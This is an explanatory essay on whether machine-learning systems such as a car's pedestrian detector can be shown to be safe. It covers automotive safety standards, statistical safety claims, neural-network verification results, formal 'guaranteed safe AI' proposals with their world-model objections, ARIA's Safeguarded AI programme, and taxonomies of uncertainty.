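# Can a machine-learning system be stated to be safe? Complexity, uncertainty and the limits of safety claims

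## What it means to claim that a machine-learning system is safe

A pedestrian detector is the part of a car's software that finds people in camera images. It is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network labels example images correctly. When the detector reports a person in the car's path, other software can apply the brakes. Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that studies how far people can rely on such a component and what a manufacturer has to show before calling it safe.

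A claim that a pedestrian detector is safe can't mean that it detects everyone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads (Carrier Management, 2025). A newer IIHS study suggests that reflective clothing may make pedestrians invisible to some of these systems. In tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, night-time impact avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. However, the effect of high-visibility clothing in the AAA tests ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

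The 27 percent figure supports the claim that pedestrians are better off with the braking system than without it, but it doesn't establish how often the system misses someone or whether that is too often. It is also an average over all roads, so it combines places where the system helps with unlit roads where it barely does. The consequences of a miss also depend on the detector's job. In a car with emergency braking, the driver is still supposed to be watching the road, and if the detector misses a pedestrian, the driver gets no help. If a manufacturer puts the same detector, with the same miss rate, into a car that drives itself, nobody is there to brake after a miss, though another sensor may detect the pedestrian.

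### Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk

Engineers can call a system safe even if some risk remains. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448), a standard for carmakers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk for an acceptable level of safety. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts" (ISO, 2022). Safety therefore depends partly on a social judgement, which measuring the system cannot settle.

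A hazard is a potential source of harm, and ISO 21448 places hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. The detector only draws boxes on a picture. The hazard appears when the detector fails to draw a box around a person and the car keeps driving towards them. A claim about the detector alone is always incomplete, because a safety claim has to connect the detector's errors to what the car then does.

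Some risk remains after a manufacturer has applied every safety measure. The manufacturer needs to compare this residual risk with an agreed limit, called the acceptance criterion. ISO gives two examples of how to set one. An engineer might use traffic statistics to derive a tolerable rate of one accident per X kilometres, where ISO leaves the value of X to whoever applies the standard. For a lane-keeping assistant that tugs at the steering when it shouldn't, an engineer might instead compare the tug with a sideways gust of wind, which drivers already know how to handle.

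The limit also needs conditions attached. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day, in which a system is supposed to work. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the domain is what the manufacturer wrote down, which may be wider or narrower than what the car can handle. If a manufacturer left unlit roads out of the domain, the safety claim would become easier to support but less useful to the buyer. The manufacturer would still have to consider drivers using the system on unlit roads, because ISO counts switching it on outside its domain as misuse, and the standard covers any misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

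### Claims and the arguments behind them

A safety claim is a true-or-false statement that a system's risk stays within a stated limit under stated conditions. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) take their definition of a claim from ISO 15026, ISO's general standard on assurance. As they report it, a claim limits both the values that a clearly defined property may take and the uncertainty about whether the values stay within those limits. For example, a manufacturer needs to state something like "the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in ten thousand" and also "we are 95 percent confident that it does."

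The same standard describes an assurance argument (many engineers say "safety case") as a reasoned document, open to audit, that supports a claim by setting out the reasoning, the evidence and the assumptions. Real ones are long. A toy version for the pedestrian detector could run to three lines. The 20-centimetre tolerance is Burton and Herd's own example, and the other figures are invented:

- Claim: on lit city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the detector locates pedestrians to within 20 centimetres and fails in no more than 1 of every 10,000 encounters.
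- Argument: a failure rate this low keeps the car's accident risk within the acceptance criterion, and the test images are representative of the streets where the car will drive.
- Evidence: results on images that the network never saw in training, and a review of how the manufacturer collected those images.

Most of the difficulty is in the assumption that connects the test results to the safety claim. If the test images contain hardly anyone in a reflective jacket, the results could be accurate and the claim still false, because that assumption would not hold. Engineers can make such assumptions harder to leave unstated by writing the claim as a formal contract, with assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs.

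### Faults and insufficiencies

Car safety engineering developed around failures. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from *malfunctioning* behaviour. It contains requirements for preventing or controlling faults such as a loose wire, a memory chip that corrupts a value, or a condition that a programmer has reversed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) explicitly excludes "nominal performance", which is how well the system performs when nothing is wrong. The series assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it.

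A detector that misses people in reflective jackets has no fault in this sense. The camera works and the software runs as its programmers wrote it. ISO 21448 covers such cases, which ISO says are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which has two forms. A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in the description of what the system should do. For instance, the system can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody listed it. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the system can do, such as a sensor's short range or a classifier's poor accuracy.

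An insufficiency can be present in a car for years without hurting anyone, because it has an effect only when a triggering condition, some circumstance on the road, activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The reflective jacket would work the same way in a self-driving car. A person in the jacket steps into the road at night (the triggering condition), the network handles that pattern of bright strips badly (the performance insufficiency) and doesn't detect the person, and the car doesn't slow down. Harm follows if the person is in the car's path and nothing else intervenes in time.

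Manufacturers can only deal with the triggering conditions they know about, so ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Scenarios that are not hazardous need little attention, known or not. Engineers can address known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. The problem is the hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified, which ISO's *Road vehicles -- Safety of the intended functionality*, a draft of the standard, labels "Area 3". For a manufacturer that had never tested how its cars respond to people in reflective clothing, such clothing was in Area 3 until somebody ran the test. The test did not itself make the cars safer, but it turned an unknown hazard into a known one that engineers could work on.

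*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the industry standards association ASAM, describes the aim as proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios, together with a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones. These two parts require very different evidence. A manufacturer can test the scenarios it knows about, but to show that unknown dangerous ones are rare, it has to infer something about situations it has not seen.

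In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to cover AI in cars. Its additions include a safety lifecycle for AI systems and a method for deriving their safety requirements. It sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project rather than detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, on the grounds that applications vary too much and the technology moves too fast.

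### Where learned components strain the older methods

Conventional safety engineering goes in steps. Engineers write requirements, design and build a system to meet them, and then verify that it does, with tests, models and safety cases, in the account that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) give of the process. Underneath the many standards there is a shorter list of ideas. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew out a set of principles that they regard as the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. Engineers know them as the "4+1" principles: four about requirements and behaviour, and one about confidence that applies to all the others. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) have since compared machine learning with this list. For the pedestrian detector, such a comparison goes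 roughly like this:

| Principle | Conventional braking software | Learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements address the software's part in each hazard | "Apply full braking within a set time of a valid signal" | "Detect pedestrians", with no complete description of what a pedestrian looks like |
| The intent of the requirements survives as engineers break them down | Each requirement leads to smaller ones and finally to particular lines of code | The breakdown stops early, and training images stand in for the missing detail |
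| The software satisfies its requirements | Engineers check each requirement by test, review or sometimes proof | Some errors remain, so the network meets the requirement only at some rate |
| Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour | Reviewers can find many dangerous mistakes by reading the code | Reading the weights reveals little, so engineers mostly have to run the network and watch |
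| Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Standards demand stricter methods where the risk is higher | The industry has not agreed which methods are enough |

The principles still make sense for a neural network, but the usual ways of meeting them fail. I think they fail mainly at the step where engineers would normally turn a requirement into code.

Developers choose and label images to train the network instead of writing rules for what a leg or a pushchair looks like. Their choice of images becomes, in effect, part of the specification, which Burton and Herd call an implicit specification. If the images leave out reflective jackets, the specification has a gap that no reader of the requirements document would notice.

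Code review also helps less with a neural network, because the code that runs it is mostly generic arithmetic. Much the same code could run a network that recognises road signs or one that recognises tumours. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic is correct without learning anything about whether the network detects people at dusk. That information is spread across the weights, in a form that people have great trouble reading.

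Some errors also remain after training. Burton gave an example in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), written when he was chief safety expert at the car-parts supplier Bosch. A network might rate an object as 83 percent likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human eye, it might rate the same object as 26 percent likely to be a pedestrian and 67 percent likely to be a road sign. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but the behaviour is familiar. An engineer can't fix such an error by correcting a faulty line of code, as with ordinary software, because there isn't one. Retraining on more images may remove the error but can introduce others, and Burton and Herd take it as given that any realistic application will keep some. One wrong frame need not be dangerous, since other software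 can check that a pedestrian in the middle of the picture doesn't vanish within milliseconds. But instead of showing that the software is correct, the manufacturer now has to argue that the remaining errors are rare enough, and harmless enough in combination.

### The debate over whether the argument can be made

Burton raised much of the later dispute in his 2018 post. He wrote that traditional ways of demonstrating software safety transfer badly to machine learning, and that engineers would have to argue from first principles. He also thought that a perfect assurance argument would never be possible at design time, so manufacturers would have to keep monitoring their systems on the road. In *Closing the gaps* (January 2023), Burton and McDermid traced the difficulty to complexity, arguing that more automation in an open environment, together with AI, makes behaviour hard to predict, which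 leads to uncertainty in the assurance process. In April, Burton and Herd reported "significant debate" over whether a convincing safety argument is possible at all for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply to AI the established dependability principles for high-risk computer systems, and argue that testing alone is not enough for assurance. This is a problem for the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector, because reading the code is not informative, so test results make up a large part of the evidence it can offer.

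*Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* (Burton and Herd, 2023) asserts that how far anyone can argue the safety of a learned function depends on the complexity of three things: the task and its environment, the observations (the training and test data), and the model itself. Complexity that developers can't deal with adequately leads to uncertainty, defined as any departure from fully deterministic knowledge of the system. This uncertainty affects the safety requirements, the model's performance and the assurance argument. The paper treats each dimension as a continuum. On this view, asking whether machine learning can be safe is too coarse, and it is better to ask what level of safety someone can argue for a particular function.

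Some evidence supports this for simple systems. Burton and Herd describe a 2021 project in which Burton and colleagues built what they considered a convincing and comprehensive assurance argument for a learned function. They had chosen a simple function and a simple type of model, and could establish the relevant properties of both the model and its environment with high certainty. ISO also accepts that its older fault-based standard, ISO 26262, is sufficient for some AI technology. The pedestrian detector is far from these cases on all three dimensions. City streets are hard to describe completely, any set of images covers only a small fraction of them, and the network has millions of weights. One success with a simple function doesn't show how far along the continuum such arguments can succeed, and Burton and Herd's position paper offers the dimensions as a way to judge that case by case.

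## What a definitive safety claim would say, and how far proof can support it

How hard a safety claim is to support depends on how much it asserts. The most a manufacturer could claim for its pedestrian detector is that it never fails under the conditions in its specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes this as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

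Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs and $M(i)$ is the model's output for input $i$. The formula means that for every input that meets the assumptions $A$, the output meets the guarantee $G$. For the detector, $A$ might be "a camera image from a lit city street, with the car travelling at 50 km/h or less", and $G$ might be "a box within 20 centimetres of every pedestrian in view".

This universal contract does not allow for a failure rate. A million correct detections don't prove it, because a single missed pedestrian would make it false.

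Even writing the guarantee takes work. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or hidden the person may be, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it acts unsafely. He thinks that in practice nobody will be able to prove the contract for all possible inputs, so engineers will have to infer from evidence that it holds. The usual response to this difficulty is to make a weaker claim.

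### Weaker versions of the contract

Since some risk is tolerable, engineers can replace "every input" with a probability:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} w(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} w(i)} \ \ge\ AC$$

The weight $w(i)$ is the probability that input $i$ occurs in the operational design domain. $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, expressed as a minimum success rate, so a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 becomes 0.9999. The claim is that the share of assumption-meeting inputs with an acceptable output, weighted by how often each input occurs, is at least $AC$.

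This version no longer guarantees anything about a particular person. Suppose one encounter in 20,000 involves someone in a reflective jacket after dark, and the detector misses all of them. Those misses account for only half of the permitted failures, so the claim can be true of a detector that doesn't work for road workers at night. A manufacturer could add further limits to prevent this. Burton mentions a cap on successive errors and an even spread of errors across classes of input.

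The success rate $p$ has a definite value, but nobody can calculate it, because that would require knowing how often every possible image occurs. Burton thinks that engineers can never fully characterise this distribution for something as complex as automated driving. What they can do is count successes on a finite set of test samples $j$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\#\{j : A(j) \wedge P(j, M(j))\}}{\#\{j : A(j)\}} \ \approx\ p$$

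In other words, the share of test samples with property $P$ is roughly the true success rate. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain why $P$ has replaced the guarantee $G$. During development, engineers usually can't observe whether the model's outputs would have kept the car from doing something dangerous, so they measure something related, such as the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds. But a detector with an excellent score per image might still miss the same person in ten consecutive frames, which is much more dangerous than ten scattered misses.

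The main difficulty is that the estimated failure rate only approximates the actual rate in operation, and the difference between them is unknown. Burton and Herd call this difference the "assurance gap" in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. A skewed set of test images can make it large. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at dusk, and dusk accounts for 1 percent of the test images but 10 percent of encounters on the road. The test then gives a failure rate of about 1 in 840, while the true rate is about 1 in 345. Collecting more images in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

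A manufacturer can return to a claim about the road if it admits some doubt:

$$\Pr(p \ge AC \mid \text{test results}) \ \ge\ 1 - \delta$$

This means that, given the test results, the probability that the true success rate reaches the criterion is at least $1-\delta$, for example 95 percent. This statement has the form that ISO's definition of a claim requires. Herd and Burton use the Beta distribution to calculate such a probability. If every success rate $p$ seemed equally likely before testing, the probability density of $p$ after $r$ successes and $s$ failures is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$.

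If the criterion is 99 percent and the detector finds 990 of 1,000 pedestrians, the measured rate meets the criterion exactly, but the probability that the true rate is at least 99 percent is only about 42 percent. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty, but the 42 percent figure also depends on treating the test encounters as random draws from the road and on letting $P$ stand in for $G$. In the dusk example, a manufacturer could become 95 percent confident of a false claim.

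### Proving a property of a two-neuron network

All these weaker claims rest on samples. Neural-network verification aims to prove contracts outright, without sampling. A verifier is a program that analyzes a whole range of inputs at once, instead of running the network on one image at a time. A two-neuron network is enough to show the method.

Suppose that $x$ measures how much brighter or darker a patch of a pedestrian detector's input image becomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two neurons in the detector compute $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$. Both are ReLUs, the most common kind, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Their sum $y = h_1 + h_2$ is a penalty on the detector's confidence, and the detector drops its box around a pedestrian if $y$ reaches 1.5. The task is to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5 for every $x$ from −1 to 1.

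1. The verifier bounds the input: $x$ lies between −1 and 1.
2. It propagates the bounds through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2.
3. It checks the output. The upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the check is inconclusive.

The bound is correct but too loose, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which cannot happen for any value of $x$. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is zero, and if $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is zero. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which is below 1.5, so the verifier has proved the property for infinitely many inputs with two small calculations. If either case had remained unproved, the verifier could have split it again or searched it for a counterexample, meaning a value of $x$ that makes the detector drop its box.

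Splitting makes verification slow. In the worst case, each ReLU that can switch between zero and positive doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them give about a billion. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem.

The proof builds networks that encode logic puzzles, and one benchmark in this year's competition for verifiers uses the same idea. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and some permitted combination of inputs makes the output 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. But worst-case hardness doesn't determine how hard a particular network is to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural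 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 of the puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables each.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a more refined way of propagating bounds with the kind of splitting shown above. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of the best results that Ladner and colleagues report for a single tool:

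| Network | Size | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | The advice meets set conditions over whole ranges of aircraft states | All 186 settled: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 inputs | Two safety conditions hold everywhere in a bounded state space | All 12 settled: 6 proofs, 6 counterexamples |
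| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | The class stays the same if some or all pixels change slightly | 18 proofs out of 18 |
| Cut-down YOLO, an object detector | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object if pixels change slightly | 66 proofs out of 72 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The class stays the same if pixels change slightly | 36 of 45 settled, all by counterexample |
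| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | The class stays the same if the camera moves or turns by a tiny amount | 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples out of 100 |

The ACAS Xu problems once took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle every one within a limit of about two minutes. VGG-16 is as large as many networks that could run in a car, so the number of weights alone no longer rules out a proof.

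The properties being proved are a bigger limitation. For image networks, most are forms of local robustness, meaning that the output stays correct for all images very close to one test image. In the indoor benchmark, "close" means camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A pedestrian taking one step changes the image far more. Even a million such proofs would leave out nearly all the images a manufacturer's cars will encounter, because each proof covers only a small neighbourhood around one test image.

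Networks also often lack local robustness, as the counterexamples for the traffic signs show. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this currently makes the networks less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 84 percent of small test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66 percent. A network with the same architecture, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57 percent correctly, and a verifier could certify 35 percent.

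ACAS Xu comes much closer to the universal contract, because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft and an engineer can write the assumption $A$ as a range for each of them. Nobody can write an equivalent assumption for the pedestrian detector. It would need a rule that picks out, from all possible grids of pixels, exactly those that show a person on a lit street, and an engineer with that rule would hardly need the network.

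One benchmark partly gets around this by joining the network under test to a generator, a second network that draws camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings. The verifier can then check whether the estimated distance is right for every image the generator draws within a small range of settings. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems. But this check covers only the generator's images, and someone still has to argue that they include what a real camera will see.

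Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, and near a boundary this difference can change the verdict. As a long-term goal, the organisers want to require tools to output proofs with their verdicts, so that people would no longer have to trust the verifier.

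### Why undecidability does not settle the question

Some arguments against safety proofs appeal to limits on what algorithms can decide, not just to the effort a proof takes. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If safety is a property of behaviour, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe.

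But a manufacturer needs a proof about only one network, not all programs, and that network performs a fixed number of steps and then stops. It also has finitely many inputs. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, with 256 levels per channel, can take about $10^{19{,}500}$ forms. Given a precise definition of the guarantee, a computer could in principle check them all, so the question is decidable. The check would never finish in practice, but the two-neuron example shows how a proof can avoid checking inputs one by one.

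Alfonseca and colleagues argued similarly about far more capable systems in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, claiming that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, disputes the popular reading that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. If that reading were right, it would count against the whole established field of formal verification.

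Undecidability matters for an AI agent that can write and run arbitrary programs with no limit on time or memory, because no general method could predict everything it might do. Its developers can still restrict it to actions that have been proven safe. This would also rule out many safe actions that nobody has managed to prove safe, making the agent less useful. The theorem doesn't determine how much less useful it would be.

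### Guaranteed safe AI and the world-model objection

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a comparable assurance such as a bound on the probability of harm, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

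For the pedestrian detector, this would link the boxes it draws on an image to what the car then does. A world model can include the car, its brakes and the person in the road, so the guarantee can cover collisions.

A simple example is a model in which a car drives at 50 km/h, starts braking half a second after it detects a pedestrian, and slows by 7 metres per second every second, while the pedestrian stands still. The car covers 6.9 metres before it brakes and 13.8 metres while braking, so it never hits a pedestrian it detects at least 21 metres ahead. On a wet road, where the car might slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 31 metres. The proof is still valid for the model, but the model no longer matches the road. The proof also assumes that the car detects the pedestrian at least 21 metres ahead, which the neural network has to do.

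This mismatch is the main objection to the approach. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has produced one about the behaviour of a machine in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that internal bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk.

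Dickson also objects that a model needs accurate data about the starting state of the world as well as accurate laws. Someone must also physically inspect the machine to check that it matches the one in the proof and has no hidden defects or back doors. For the threats that worry AI safety researchers most, he thinks the modelling is out of reach. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people might require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells over years, whereas in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

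Defenders of the approach have some good replies. One, which appears alongside *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that Dickson attacks a claim the proposals don't make. The proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires checking sequences against a specification but not simulating a body. More generally, a world model only has to allow for everything that could happen, without predicting what will. For example, a model can let pedestrians run in any direction at up to some maximum speed, with no theory of their intentions. A proof that holds for every such movement also holds for the real ones, as long as nobody runs faster. This replaces an impossible modelling task with an assumption that people can check, but if the limits are too generous, a car may be provably safe only if it hardly moves.

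Another reply is to measure the model's errors and correct them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and build from it a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agents would detect and correct deviations from the specification while operating. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers learned such models with a measurable error. This is promising, but if the error is estimated from samples of the world, the result is a proof combined with a statistical estimate. That estimate raises the same doubts as the detector's measured success rate, because the samples may include too few scenes at dusk or too few reflective jackets.

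So the objection limits what "guaranteed" can mean in guaranteed safe AI, but doesn't defeat the approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification gives a 100 percent guarantee "given specified assumptions", and that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

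The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in 2024 and aimed to use advanced AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only if its actions pass verification.

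The programme has since changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was little point in paying a dedicated team to develop specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that work and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second phase of applications involving physical systems and shifted its applications work mainly to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

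*Safeguarded AI* reports that ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for the change, but the change also moves the programme to systems for which the world-model objection is weakest. A program is already a mathematical object, so a model of it can be nearly exact, at least while the hardware works correctly. Physical systems remain a later goal, and Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices among them.

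### Whether cheaper proofs remove the bottleneck

Machine-checked proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, because AI can now do much of the work. AI can also help build the verification tools. Wehbe and Bak, of Stony Brook University, had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write a new verifier, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second in the verification competition, settling 3,108 problems in the main track without an incorrect answer, close behind a winner that builds on years of published research.

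For ordinary software, reducing the labour of proof could matter a great deal. In a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann points out that the effort of proof has historically grown disproportionately with the size of a system, and that AI could change this. Engineers can state fairly exactly what a firewall or a cryptographic library should do, so the labour of proof was a large part of the problem of verifying such software.

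For the pedestrian detector it was a smaller part. Ammann expects that as proof gets easier, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding ways for people to write and audit these, along with monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the world model. In the braking example, such a monitor could have detected the wet road if it measured grip, but it could not detect a pedestrian whom none of its sensors picked up.

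Dickson had predicted much the same division of labour. He accepted that AI would help prove theorems, but saw little sign that it would soon help as much with modelling and specification, and he expected major help only from superintelligence. That forecast may be too pessimistic, since AI has advanced faster than even the programme's founder expected. AI can already help draft a specification, and easily produced proofs let engineers explore what a draft implies. For example, they might discover that a car that never moves would satisfy "never hit a pedestrian".

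Still, however capable AI becomes, a small, trusted program can check a finished proof but not a specification or a world model. The check works even if an unreliable AI model wrote the proof. But if the definition of "pedestrian" leaves out people in wheelchairs, valid proofs that use it will still pass.

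## Uncertainty as deviation from fully deterministic knowledge

A manufacturer can doubt a claim about its pedestrian detector for several different reasons. The test may be too small, the streets may differ from the test images, or the definition of "pedestrian" may leave out people in wheelchairs. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd call all of these uncertainty. They use the definition from *Defining Uncertainty*, by Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in which uncertainty is any departure from "the unachievable ideal of completely deterministic knowledge of the relevant system".

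Walker and colleagues wrote for analysts who build models to support policy decisions, such as how to reduce nutrient discharge into water. Analysts in different disciplines used the same words for different kinds of uncertainty, so the paper proposes a common vocabulary. This vocabulary covers modellers' uncertainty about a model's results, but not policymakers' uncertainty about how to value those results. A manufacturer also has to ask how much risk is tolerable, so safety engineers need to apply the definition of uncertainty more widely than Walker and colleagues did.

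Completely deterministic knowledge would let an engineer predict exactly which pedestrians the detector will miss, and when. Even a perfectly accurate miss rate would not allow this. Since the ideal is unachievable, every real system involves some uncertainty, and uncertainty alone is no reason to reject a safety claim. The "relevant system" depends on the claim. It could be the network alone for a claim about the network's arithmetic, but for a claim about road safety it includes the car, the street and the people on it.

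Elsewhere in the paper, Walker and colleagues describe uncertainty as a departure from "complete determinism". This wording is about the world, which may be partly random, whereas their better-known wording is about what somebody knows of it. They wanted the term to cover both lack of knowledge and variability in the system itself.

More information doesn't always reduce uncertainty in this sense, because research can reveal that a process is more complex than people thought. For instance, an engineer who read the AAA's results on high-visibility clothing would know more but have reason to be less confident in any single night-time detection rate.

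### Location, level and nature

Walker and colleagues describe each uncertainty along three dimensions. One is location, the part of the model where the uncertainty arises. Suppose a manufacturer simulates traffic to estimate how often its cars will hit someone. Whether to include cyclists is a question of context, meaning where the model's boundary lies. The rule by which simulated pedestrians decide to cross belongs to the model's structure, and a programming bug belongs to its technical implementation. Traffic counts are inputs, and the strength of the brakes is a parameter. Uncertainties in all of these contribute to uncertainty in the estimated crash rate.

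The level of an uncertainty is its place on a scale from determinism to total ignorance, with three steps in between:

- Statistical uncertainty is whatever statistics can describe adequately, such as the margin of error around a miss rate.
- Scenario uncertainty means that people can describe several possible outcomes but can't give their probabilities. For example, a city may or may not allow electric scooters on its pavements during the years when a car is in use.
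- Recognised ignorance means that people know they don't understand the mechanism. Engineers might know that some reflective jackets defeat a detector without knowing why, or what else would.

In total ignorance, people don't know that they are missing something. Walker and colleagues draw this end of the scale as an arrow that continues off the diagram, because nobody can know the full extent of their own ignorance.

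The third dimension, nature, separates uncertainty due to imperfect knowledge from uncertainty due to inherent variability. Someone who throws a fair coin knows that heads will come up half the time but can't predict the next throw. If the coin is biased by an unknown amount, the thrower is also uncertain about the frequency of heads, and more throws would reduce that uncertainty.

Walker and colleagues warn against attending only to statistical uncertainty. Focusing on it alone makes sense if the model's relationships are roughly right and its data represent the conditions of use. Otherwise, deeper uncertainties deserve attention first. In the earlier test with too few images taken at dusk, for example, a smaller margin of error would not have made up for the skewed sample.

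### Risk, chance and things nobody has thought of

The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" more narrowly in 1921. He separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Burton and Herd credit him with three types of decision. Under certainty, the decision-maker knows the consequences of every option. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible futures and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows only the possible futures. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, trace much the same division to Luce and Raiffa (1957).

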